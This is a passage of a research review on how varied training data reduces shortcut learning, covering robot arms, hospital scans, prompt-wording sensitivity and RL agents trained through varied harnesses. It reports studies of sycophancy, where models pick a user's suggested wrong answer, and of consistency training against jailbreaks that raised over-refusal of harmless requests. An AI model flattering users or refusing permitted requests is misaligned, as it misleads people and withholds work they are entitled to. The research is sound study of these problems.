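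They tested these ideas with a simulated arm that had to move a bowl to a plate. Each of the two components paired a different set of bowl positions with a different range of viewpoints, and the researchers tested the policies with the pairings swapped. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, all the policies failed completely, including one pretrained on large robot datasets. When the ranges were wider or closer together, the policies began to succeed. Widening the ranges also brought their edges closer, which may be why it helped. Each task had 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data stayed the same when only the viewpoints changed, but not when the researchers added bowl positions.

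More variety could also do harm. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The change had improved coverage but also strengthened the correlation between viewpoint and task.

A small experiment on a real robot arm produced a remedy that takes little effort. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks, filming one task only with the left camera and the other only with the right. They then swapped the cameras and ran ten trials per condition. The shortcut score is a human rating of how far the robot did the task filmed with that camera in training instead of the one requested.

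| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| The same, plus a third task filmed with both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| The same two tasks, plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third task increased both the amount and the variety of the data. But quantity alone is an unlikely explanation, because none of the added demonstrations showed either original task from the other camera. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar effect when rewording some people's biographies improved a language model's answers about other people.

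This account also helps explain the good results from 32 environments. Each of those policies learned only one task, so it could not learn to identify the task from the room. Xing and colleagues also cite π0.5 as support, saying that it largely avoided Open X-Embodiment. That example is doubtful, because Black and colleagues pretrained the model on laboratory data that included this collection, and excluded those data only from the final stage of training. Performance fell when they also left the data out of pretraining. Fragmented data may therefore be useful early in training if a more coherent set follows.

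### A second hospital

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found the same problem in medical imaging. They trained models with and without data from an additional hospital. In many cases the added data made the model worse, even though it made the training data more similar to the test data. The experiment tested which data to include and did not hold the quantity fixed.

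The explanation is that the added data created a link between disease and hospital, like the one the pneumonia classifier used. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 scans, and 100 of A's and 500 of B's come from patients with a disease. A model trained on A alone cannot use A's characteristic image marks to predict disease, because every scan has them. Once B's scans are added, the marks become informative, since a scan from B is five times as likely to show the disease. The model may then read the same faint shadow as disease at B and as normal at A. This would harm healthy patients at B and sick patients at A, and the average accuracy could hide this harm.

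Compton and colleagues tried balancing the data, which removed the false link and improved performance in some cases but not in others. Balancing can also discard useful data. In the example, a trainer who wanted to lower B's disease rate to A's 10% while keeping all its healthy patients would have to discard about 444 of its 500 scans of the disease, and those scans may be why the second hospital was worth adding.

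## Fine-tuning experiments with varied wording and format

Irrelevant features are harder to list for text than for medical scans, which usually come with the name of a hospital, so a trainer can check whether the hospital predicts the disease. The same question can appear in a *prompt*, the text that a language model receives, in other words, in a new layout, with its answer options reordered, at greater length, after an unrelated paragraph, or in the voice of a particular kind of person. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) lists punctuation, capital letters and the order of worked examples as further changes that look irrelevant but can significantly alter a model's output.

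### One change, two tasks

Each of these changes is a nuisance factor in some tasks and decisive in others.

| Change to the prompt | Irrelevant if the task is to | Decisive if the task is to |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym replaces one word | name the sentence's topic | count the sentence's letters |
| Indentation disappears | translate a recipe | find the bug in a Python program |
| Answer options change order | name the capital of Australia | pick the first option listed |
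| The user turns out to be a child | add 17 and 25 | explain how vaccines work |
| A review becomes longer | judge whether the reviewer was pleased | check it against a 100-word limit |
| An unrelated paragraph comes first | answer the question after it | summarise the whole prompt |

An image classifier has one task, so its trainer can decide in advance that lighting doesn't matter. A language model has to ignore indentation in some prompts and rely on it in others, so its trainer has to decide for each task whether it is safe to vary a feature while holding the answer fixed. A model that learned to ignore indentation everywhere would be worse at programming.

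A reader of *Broadening the training set for alignment* raised a deeper objection, that it is unclear what broadening text data along a dimension would mean. When a network approximates a function of real numbers, it is clear which inputs lie inside the training range, but token sequences have no such natural ordering. The reader thought it would be circular to use how badly the model predicts a piece of text as the measure, because this defines unfamiliar text as whatever is unfamiliar to the model. The reader also suspected that covering even slightly more of such a vast space would make the examples many orders of magnitude sparser.

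Herd replied that he meant abstract dimensions such as harmlessness or instruction-following, and that a model's dimensions probably depend on its training. For example, a model might represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can check, and training meant to strengthen the first could strengthen the second instead.

The objection is stronger against coverage than against decorrelation. A trainer can stop a model from relying on a turn of phrase by making the phrase uninformative, without covering the space of possible phrases. Most experiments accordingly specify one kind of change, such as rewording, generate many instances of it and test on new instances. They don't measure how far a new prompt is from the training data, so nobody can tell whether it is surrounded by training examples or far outside them.

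### How much the format matters

In 2024 Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in accuracy between prompts that differed only in details such as spacing, capital letters and separators, according to the review of earlier work by Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. A more recent measure, introduced in *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), is the range of a model's accuracy across *wrappers*, which are instructions meant to change only the format of the output:

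$$\text{FSI} = \max_{w}\,\text{acc}(w) - \min_{w}\,\text{acc}(w).$$

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly under its best wrapper and 65% under its worst, its index is 15 points. Prompts were padded to a fixed number of characters so that length would not vary with format. Across 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks, sensitivity differed sharply between models.

An index of this kind can miss much of the problem, because it averages over questions before comparing prompts. Suppose a model gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right with one wording and questions 2, 3 and 4 right with another. Its accuracy is 75% either way, yet half of its answers depend on the wording. Sadrieh compares two gaps between the best and worst wording, one calculated for the dataset as a whole and one calculated for each question and then averaged:

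$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{span}_{\text{dataset}}}{\text{span}_{\text{question}}}.$$

In the example, the first gap is 0 and the second is 0.5, so $\rho$ is 1. When $\rho$ is 0, the same wording is best for every question. Across four models, $\rho$ averaged 54%, and on some tasks it exceeded 70%. On average, then, more than half of the sensitivity came from particular combinations of wording and question, and searching for the single best prompt cannot remove that part.

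### Answering by sentence pattern

Some of this sensitivity may come from shortcuts. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The two sentences have the same *syntactic template*, or sequence of parts of speech. If most training questions with that template are about geography, a model can answer from the template and the place name without using the meaning of the sentence.

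To test this under controlled conditions, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, and gave each type of fact its own template. They kept the wording neutral, as in "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", so that no single word would reveal the subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on the resulting 21,606 examples. They then asked the models for the same facts with some words replaced, the sentence restructured, or a template borrowed from another subject area. The table gives the share of correct answers from the smallest and largest models.

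| Test sentence | 1 billion parameters, usual area | 1 billion, other area's template | 13 billion, usual area | 13 billion, other area's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

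Using antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence but hardly changed the answers, while using a template from another area cut accuracy by about half. A larger model handled paraphrases better, but not templates from other areas.

The table supports a narrower conclusion than the Paris example suggests. Accuracy collapsed when random words were substituted, even though the sequence of parts of speech stayed the same, so the models were not responding to grammar alone. They may have relied partly on words that the antonym substitutions left unchanged. The neutral wording is also ambiguous. If every sentence states only that two things are associated, its form may be the best clue to which association the question is about. A model that treats a sentence in the genre form as a question about genre could be following the only convention it was taught.

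The researchers also looked for the problem in existing models, using FlanV2, a collection of training tasks, each with a fixed set of templates. For a task of classifying tweets as positive or negative, they replaced words in the templates with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B, which had trained on this task, was 85% accurate in its usual area and 48% accurate outside it. For GPT-4o the figures were 69% and 36%, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained on FlanV2. Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

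Part of this gap follows from how Shaib and colleagues sorted the templates. They counted a template as belonging to the usual area if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as outside it if the model had failed. A prompt that failed will often fail again when reworded with synonyms, whatever the reason for the first failure. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because the researchers set the link between template and subject themselves.

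### Several prompts for each task

Two early instruction-following models, T0 and FLAN, were trained in 2022 on several hand-written prompts for each task, before anyone had measured these effects closely. Sadrieh reports that the varied prompts worked better than standard instruction tuning. In later tests, models trained on instructions still did worse when a valid instruction used unfamiliar phrasing.

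One reason, suggested by the results on FlanV2, is that varied wording still identifies the task if each task has ten prompts that no other task uses. Xing's robot policies had the same problem when each camera viewpoint appeared in only one task.

In *PAFT* (short for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning), Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) automated the writing of prompts and used far more of them.

1. Ten commercial language models write prompts for a task, some by imitating human-written examples and some without any examples.
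2. The program sets some prompts aside for testing. In the experiments, 400 were for training and 50 for testing.
3. Training draws one prompt at random, combines it with a question from the dataset and updates the model.
4. It keeps that prompt for a few updates, four by default, and then draws another. This continues for three passes through the data.

The method varies the wording but keeps the same questions. The researchers applied it to Llama 3 8B on five tests of reasoning and reading comprehension. They compared the result with the model before fine-tuning and with models fine-tuned on a single prompt, which they chose in four ways. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 50 test prompts, averaged over the five tests.

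| Prompt used in fine-tuning | Average accuracy | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 61.2% | 8.4 |
| Written by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 |
| Most accurate on the training set | 80.3% | 3.6 |
| Chosen by BATprompt, a search for robust prompts | 81.6% | 3.5 |
| Chosen by ZOPO, a search for accurate prompts | 83.3% | 3.6 |
| 400 prompts in rotation (PAFT) | 87.5% | 1.3 |

The last row uses the default settings for every test. The paper's headline comparison uses the best setting for each test, but this barely changes the average accuracy. Spread changed most on Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, falling from 8.0 with the human-written prompt to about 1. In most cases ten good prompts were enough for strong performance, and further prompts added little. This partly answers the worry that text has too many dimensions to cover.

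However, the 50 test prompts were a random sample from the same pool as the 400, written by the same ten models. Like the unseen materials in the rendered rooms, they were new examples of a familiar kind. A prompt from a hurried user who leaves out half the instruction might be very different from any in that pool.

### When different wordings pull in different directions

Overall scores can be similar across prompts even when scores on individual questions differ, as in the four-question example. Sadrieh therefore trained models on several wordings at once and measured how much the score on each question varied between wordings. The models were tested on datasets they had not trained on, which is harder than handling new prompts for a familiar task. Mixing the wordings in the ordinary way gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation.

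One explanation involves the *gradients*, the adjustments to the model's parameters computed from each training example. For 57% of parameters, at least two wordings of the same examples produced adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging across wordings cancelled about a fifth of the total size of the adjustments.

Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, first discards the smallest adjustments for each wording. For each parameter, it then totals the positive and negative adjustments separately and averages only those on the side with the larger total. If three wordings produce adjustments of +3, +2 and −4, ordinary training applies their mean, about +0.33, whereas Prompt-TIES applies +2.5. This method and a close variant nearly halved the variation within questions with little loss of accuracy, but only in models whose parameters were all trainable.

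Sadrieh's improvement suggests that the cancellation was removing useful adjustments as well as accidents of wording. It could have been harmless, because the part of an adjustment that reverses with the wording could be the part that encodes the wording. In theory, augmentation reduces variance by averaging out such accidents.

### The same question in four formats

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the answer as well as the wording of the question in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions, with three paraphrases in each format. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly.

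To control for the amount of training data, the experiment compared two versions of GLM4-9B trained on the same number of examples. One was trained only on multiple-choice questions, and the other was trained with a random 30% of the questions in all four formats.

| Training of GLM4-9B | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
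| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| Multiple choice only, same quantity | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| 30% of questions in four formats | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| All questions in four formats, about twice the quantity | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |

Training on more multiple-choice questions improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions but did not improve consistency across formats. Using more varied examples, while keeping their number fixed, raised the share of questions solved in all four formats by about five percentage points.

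Even after full training, the model failed in at least one format on four fifths of the questions. Some of that failure is to be expected, because format also changes how hard a question is. A list of options provides information that an open question lacks, and a true-or-false question is easy to guess. Human checkers also judged that about 8% of a sample of rewrites did not preserve the intended answer.

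### Answering alike with and without a cue

All of these methods need correct answers for the varied prompts, whereas *consistency training* takes its targets from the model itself. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it against *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. They paired each clean two-option question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", with a wrapped version in which the user first expresses a preference for the wrong option.

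In the simpler of two methods, the model answers the clean question, and training then teaches it to give that same answer to the wrapped one. The other method works on the model's internal activity. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2,$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}(p)$ is the activity at token $t$ and layer $l$ for prompt $p$. The current parameters are $\theta$, and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ are the parameters before this training. The average covers only the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. AugMix's penalty for inconsistent predictions had a similar aim.

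The researchers trained the model on questions from three collections and tested it on a fourth, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user had suggested.

| Model | Before training | Trained on its own answers | Trained on its internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
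| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Training on the model's own answers left accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions unchanged or slightly higher in the Gemma models, and lowered it by about one percentage point in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

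The method can only spread behaviour that the model already has. If the model answers the clean question wrongly, it learns to be wrong consistently. It might also learn to ignore details that matter, since a user's opinion is irrelevant to arithmetic but essential in a request for a letter arguing the user's case. Irpan and colleagues found little loss of general ability but did not test this exhaustively. When they applied the same training to safety, Flash became much better at declining disguised harmful requests, but on one test the share of harmless requests that it answered fell from 98% to 73%. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce this drop.

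### New instructions instead of new wording

In research on instructions, "diversity" often means a wider range of things to do, rather than varied wording or format. In *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) studied this with a task in which each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of letters. For instance, the rule aa → bac turns "caaba" into "cbacba". A different rule requires a different output, so adding rules varies a relevant feature of the data, unlike adding prompts in PAFT.

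The researchers trained small language models on a million examples each and varied the number of distinct rules, so more rules meant fewer examples per rule. Models trained on fewer than about 300 rules failed on new ones, however many examples of each rule they had, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded. The paper puts the minimum at 300 in one place and 500 in another, so the threshold is approximate. An earlier paper, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), also found that with a fixed amount of data, adding instructions helped more than adding examples of each. A plausible reason is that a model can learn a few hundred rules separately, but with many more it does better to read the rule it is given.

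Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were too alike. When every rule involved strings with a special structure, such as letters repeated several times in a row, models trained on 500 or fewer rules never applied less restricted rules successfully. Using more rules helped, as did mixing several structures.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained model, to apply algebraic identities. With the number of training examples fixed at 50,000, training on more identities improved performance on new ones. A model that specialised in a few identities handled more complicated expressions better when some examples of other identities were added to its training data, but worse when these replaced too many of the specialised examples.

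These thresholds cannot serve as targets for varied wording. PAFT's ten prompts and the thousand rewriting rules are not comparable quantities, and PAFT used a pretrained model while the other model was trained from scratch. Even if diversity is decisive, a trainer still has to check whether the new examples change the correct response.

### Reach and model size

There is little evidence that varying wording or format helps with other kinds of change. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of difficult tasks, Liu and colleagues' training in four formats raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the format. The model with extra multiple-choice practice did slightly better than the four-format model on two of the three formats tested and worse on open questions. Irpan and colleagues tested new questions, but the cue was still a user suggesting a wrong answer. Sadrieh tried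 two earlier methods that reward a model for treating different wordings alike, but their benefits did not carry over from the training data to the test data. As with corrupted photographs, the protection seems to extend mainly to changes similar to those in training.

Larger models may have less to gain, but the comparison depends on whether gains are measured in relative terms or in percentage points. Training GLM4-32B on all four formats raised the share of solvable questions it solved in every format from 28.9% to 33.3%. This is a relative gain of 15%, compared with 35% for the 9-billion-parameter model, although the two gains are close in percentage points. The larger model was already more consistent before this training than the smaller one was after it. In the sycophancy experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only about three points, but it had fewer errors to correct. Training on its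 own answers reduced how often it chose the suggested answer by 23%, compared with 25% to 36% for the Gemma models.

Sensitivity to prompts does not reliably disappear in larger models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected. Sadrieh cites a test of the Llama 2 chat models in which the spread across prompts grew slightly, from 0.133 with 7 billion parameters to 0.156 with 70 billion.

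A larger gap in the evidence concerns models that reason at length before answering. Irpan and colleagues switched off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Shaib and colleagues did not study such models. Reasoning might help a model notice that a cue is irrelevant, or it might give the cue more steps at which to influence the answer.

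## Reinforcement-learning experiments with language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act, for example by running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. This surrounding software is the agent's *harness*. It supplies the standing instructions (the *system prompt*), offers a set of tools, carries out the actions that the model writes, and returns the results as text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task through the harness, a program checks the outcome, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. The experiments in this section mostly use a method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, every action in that attempt receives the weight

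$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, actions in the successful attempts get a weight of about +1.73 and actions in the failed ones about −0.58. The weight applies to everything the model did in the attempt, including habits that work only in that harness. As with the CoinRun agents that learned to run to the right, a shortcut that succeeds earns the same reward as a general skill.

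### Practice in one environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested how well reinforcement learning generalises. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments: a shopping site, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. The training transferred well within an environment. When the larger model was trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

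Transfer between environments was much weaker. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment used for training, while the average score in the other four changed by between −3.2 and +6.7 points. Some individual scores changed much more. Training the larger model in the grid world cut its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3, whereas training it with the search engine raised that score to 47.1. Xi and colleagues link the weak transfer to differences in background knowledge, observations and available actions.

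### Adding irrelevant text

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta tested whether irrelevant text in the training environment could reduce such losses. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments: a shopping site, a household, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target.

The untrained model almost never succeeded at shopping or laboratory tasks, so its performance on them could hardly fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. They trained Model A briefly with reinforcement learning on the shopping site, and Model B to imitate recorded attempts from the laboratory, the household and the shopping site.

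They then trained each model in one environment for 150 updates and tested it in the others. In a second set of runs, they inserted random text into the observations:

- in the household, sentences about objects with no part in the task, such as a rusty thermos near the sink;
- on the shopping site, advertisements, trivial product details and unsuitable products;
- in Sokoban, lines about objects outside the grid, such as a broken crate beyond the wall.

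The task's goals, rewards and available actions stayed the same. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, in the environments not used for that run, calculated from the published scores. Each score is an average over three training runs. Model A's averages leave out the laboratory, where it almost always failed.

| Starting model and training environment | Before this training | After, ordinary observations | After, with added text |
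|---|---|---|---|
| A, household | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| A, shopping | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| A, Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| B, household | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| B, shopping | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| B, Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The added text improved the average in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% in relative terms. For model A, Liu and colleagues report relative gains of 33% to 43%, but the success rates they report give only 20% to 30%. Success in the training environment changed by no more than about four percentage points in either direction, so the improvement elsewhere came with little loss there.

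The text mainly reduced forgetting, since 14 of the 15 separate scores behind the last column were still below the starting model's score in the same environment. The test environments were not entirely new to the models, because both starting models had already practised on the shopping site and model B had also imitated attempts in the household and the laboratory.

### How much text, and why it might help

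Liu and colleagues found that adding too little text made no noticeable difference and adding too much made the task hard to learn. They recommend increasing the amount until success in the training environment drops significantly. Adding the text to only half of the attempts also helped keep the task learnable. They do not report scores for the amounts they rejected, so readers cannot tell how sharply the benefit depends on the amount.

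The amounts of text they chose to add differed widely. By their formulas, they added 25 sentences to each household observation for model A and 16 for model B, eight lines to each Sokoban observation, and only about two sentences to each product page on the shopping site.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that fuller observations make the agent practise extracting what matters, and that this skill carries over to other environments. When they compared the four environments without added text, training in the laboratory and in Sokoban preserved the most performance elsewhere, and training in the household preserved the least. Household observations were also the shortest, averaging about 1,600 characters compared with 2,900 to 3,100 for the others. Length does not explain all the differences, because shopping pages were almost as long as Sokoban descriptions, but training on them preserved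 less performance. The researchers attribute this to the simpler planning that shopping requires.

This explanation differs from the usual argument for domain randomisation, in which a model learns to ignore a factor that will vary when it is deployed. An agent on a shopping site has no need to ignore broken crates. If the explanation is right, the benefit comes from general practice at filtering out irrelevant details, and it matters little what those details are.

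The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the added text helped. For model B, two sentences per product page produced a relative gain of 33%, while 16 sentences per household observation produced 7%, so the gain did not increase with the amount of text. Because the added text was random, the experiment changed both the length and variety of the observations. A control that added the same irrelevant sentences to every observation would separate the two effects. Jakobi's early robot controllers learned to depend on noise that was present in every trial, which suggests that variety could matter more than length.

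Liu and colleagues also provide some evidence on reasoning, which the studies of prompt wording did not examine. Their agents normally reasoned step by step before each action. Switching this off usually lowered success in other environments, even when it did no harm in the training environment. For example, after training on household tasks, model B's success rate at shopping was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Reasoning therefore helped to preserve performance, but the results do not show that it can replace varied training, because the agents that gained from added text were already reasoning.

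### Varying the harness

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* changed what the agent read about its surroundings. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks and files the same and changed the harness. They divided it into five components and had a language model write two alternative versions of each.

| Component | Original | First alternative | Second alternative |
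|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules within a product description | The same rules within a story |
| Tool interface | Plain tool names | Related names, plus tools that do nothing | Meaningless names, plus tools that do nothing |
| Observations | Raw output of each tool | Output with details of a simulated server | Output with tags for duration, exit code and so on |
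| Context management | Full history | Summary of older steps, last five turns kept | Summary in a separate file, last three turns kept |
| Workflow | No set procedure | Plan before acting | Plan first and check progress every three steps |

Some of these features, such as the server details around a tool's output, are nuisance factors in the strict sense because changing them leaves the best action unchanged. Others affect how the agent achieves success without changing what counts as success. If the file editor has a different name, the agent has to write a different command, and if the harness discards old messages, the agent may need to take notes. These changes resemble changes in friction in a robot's environment, except that the agent can usually read about them in its prompt instead of having to infer them.

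Three versions of five components give $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues chose 18 for training by a method from the design of experiments. They required every version of a component to appear equally often, and every pair of versions from two different components to appear equally often as well. Two components have nine such pairs, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine. A standard bound for designs of this kind also requires at least

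$$1 + 5 \times (3 - 1) = 11$$

harnesses. The smallest number that meets both conditions is 18, and a suitable set of that size exists. Each version appears in six harnesses and each pair in two. For example, meaningless tool names occur twice with each of the three workflows, so an agent cannot predict the workflow from the tool names. This is decorrelation between the parts of the harness, and it prevents the kind of accidental pairing that misled Xing's robot policies.

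The researchers trained models on about 13,500 office-style tasks, such as finding information and editing files. Each of the 300 updates used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. A task appeared in two successive updates, with a different harness each time. For comparison, they trained other models with a matched budget, using only the original harness. They tested both groups on new tasks, using 18 combinations of components that were absent from training.

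They also tested the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, whose harness was not built from these components. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. Scores are the percentage achieved on a single attempt.

| Benchmark and harness | Untrained | Original harness only | 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
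| ClawGym-Bench, new combinations | 34.80 | 48.12 | 58.60 |
| ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | 37.56 | 46.02 | 49.62 |
| JobBench-Easy, new combinations | 8.44 | 14.79 | 15.48 |
| JobBench-Easy, Claude Code | 7.04 | 10.05 | 14.20 |
| PinchBench, new combinations | 49.11 | 54.51 | 58.98 |
| PinchBench, Claude Code | 51.48 | 50.25 | 59.78 |

On ClawGym-Bench, training through 18 harnesses instead of one raised the score on new combinations by more than ten points and barely changed the score in the original harness, from 59.82 to 59.63. When the harness changed, the model trained through one harness lost nearly 12 points, while the model trained through 18 lost about one. The habits that the single-harness model had learned for the original harness evidently gave it no advantage even there.

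However, the test on new combinations favours the model with varied training, which had already seen every individual version in the test. Only the complete combinations were new to it, as in Madan's grid of objects and viewpoints. The model trained through the original harness had seen only five of the 15 versions. Claude Code is a harder test of generalisation, and the gain there on ClawGym-Bench was 3.60 points.

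That gain also depends on which single harness is used for comparison. Bai and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, through three other fixed harnesses as well. In Claude Code, its average score over the three benchmarks was 28.57 after training through the original harness, 36.11 after training through the best of the others, and 37.22 after training through 18 harnesses. One well-chosen harness, which included shortened histories and regular progress checks, therefore gave most of the apparent benefit of variety in Claude Code. Training through 18 harnesses had a clearer lead on new combinations, with 40.86 against 35.79. A trainer might still prefer 18 harnesses to one because nobody knows in advance which single harness will transfer best.

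The researchers had another language model, GPT-5.4, rate the agents' behaviour in full records of their attempts. The agents improved most at keeping track of progress, following the required procedure and recovering from errors, and less at reading observations. This suggests that they did more than learn to ignore odd formatting. Some of the alternative harnesses require an agent to plan and to work with shortened histories, which gives it practice in skills that are useful elsewhere.

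### Why 18 harnesses beat 243

Bai and colleagues next varied the training set of the 4-billion-parameter model while keeping the training budget fixed. Each cell below gives the score on new combinations, followed by the score in Claude Code.

| Harnesses in training | ClawGym-Bench | PinchBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 37.33 / 38.96 | 45.60 / 40.95 |
| Three, covering every version once | 48.76 / 43.80 | 49.04 / 48.81 |
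| 18 chosen at random | 47.90 / 42.78 | 51.28 / 48.74 |
| 18 in the balanced design | 52.78 / 45.37 | 56.24 / 51.47 |

Training on three harnesses gave much of the benefit, and on ClawGym-Bench it did slightly better than training on 18 random ones. Training on all 243 did worse than training on the balanced 18, which is surprising because the 243 included the harnesses used in the test.

Bai and colleagues conclude that exhaustive coverage is not enough under a fixed budget and that how the variety is organised matters. One possible reason is that the model gets too little practice in each harness. The training budget allows 4,800 groups of eight attempts, which is about 267 groups per harness with 18 harnesses but only about 20 with 243. A model might need more than 20 groups to learn to work well in a harness.

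But too little practice with each harness cannot fully explain the result if the model learns the components separately. Each version of a component appears in a third of the harnesses in the full set, and each pair of versions in a ninth, exactly as in the balanced 18. The full set therefore gives the model just as much practice with meaningless tool names, for example, and less practice only with each combination of three or more components. That difference would explain the result only if those combinations pose problems of their own, such as when an agent loses its notes on what the meaningless names stand for halfway through a required plan.

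Another possible reason is how the researchers assigned harnesses to tasks. They gave each task one harness at random and then the most similar other harness in the training set. In their list of 18, the most similar harness always differs in two components, the tool interface and the workflow. Among all 243, it always differs in only one, so each task may have appeared in less varied forms when the training set was larger. But larger differences within a pair did not help either, since choosing the second harness at random from the 18 lowered every score by one to three points.

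Chance is a third possible explanation. Bai and colleagues averaged results over three rounds of testing but do not report repeating the training, and the comparison with 243 harnesses used only the smaller model. With a larger training budget, the full set might catch up, as the most varied training did in Behnia's work with an artificial language.

Further tests measured whether showing the same task in more than one harness helped. When training paired each task with only one of the 18 harnesses, the smaller model scored 48.21 on new combinations in ClawGym-Bench. Repeating the task with the same harness in the next update raised the score to 49.76, and repeating it with a different harness raised it to 52.78. Using four harnesses per task brought no further gain.

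Variety across tasks thus provided most of the improvement over the original harness's 37.33. By contrast, variety across people in the invented biographies did not help unless each person's biography also varied. The difference makes sense because an agent can use what it learns about a renamed tool in every task, whereas each person's employer is a separate fact.

### Varied harnesses and faulty tools in other experiments

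Another test of multiple harnesses found much smaller gains. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B to repair software using recorded attempts from four existing coding harnesses. They calculated the GRPO weights in two ways, first by comparing attempts at a task only within the same harness, and then by pooling them across harnesses. In the four training harnesses, the share of problems solved rose on average by 0.48 percentage points with the first method and 0.77 with the second. In an unseen harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. The choice of harness mattered far more, with average success ranging from 2.1% to 9.3%.

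This result suggests that training on a handful of harnesses may not produce general skill, but it does not contradict Bai's result. Le and colleagues did not train a model on a single harness, so they could not measure the effect of variety. Their model also learned from a fixed set of recordings covering 183 tasks, while Bai's models learned from their own new attempts at thousands of tasks. With so few successes, there may have been little skill to transfer.

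*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied domain randomisation to faults that agents meet when they call tools. Its 22 kinds of disturbance, based on reported software problems and earlier research, include typing errors in the request, two tools with the same name, misleading descriptions and failed calls. Across 21 models, disturbances to the wording of requests and tool descriptions reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Misleading information about tools reduced it by about 40%, and failed calls by about 30%.

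The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples, replacing the clean versions with disturbed ones. They used 16 kinds of disturbance and left out all six kinds of failed call, but the model still closed about 27% of the gap on failed calls. Its accuracy on clean requests was 64.3%, about the same as the 63.8% for a model trained on the clean examples.

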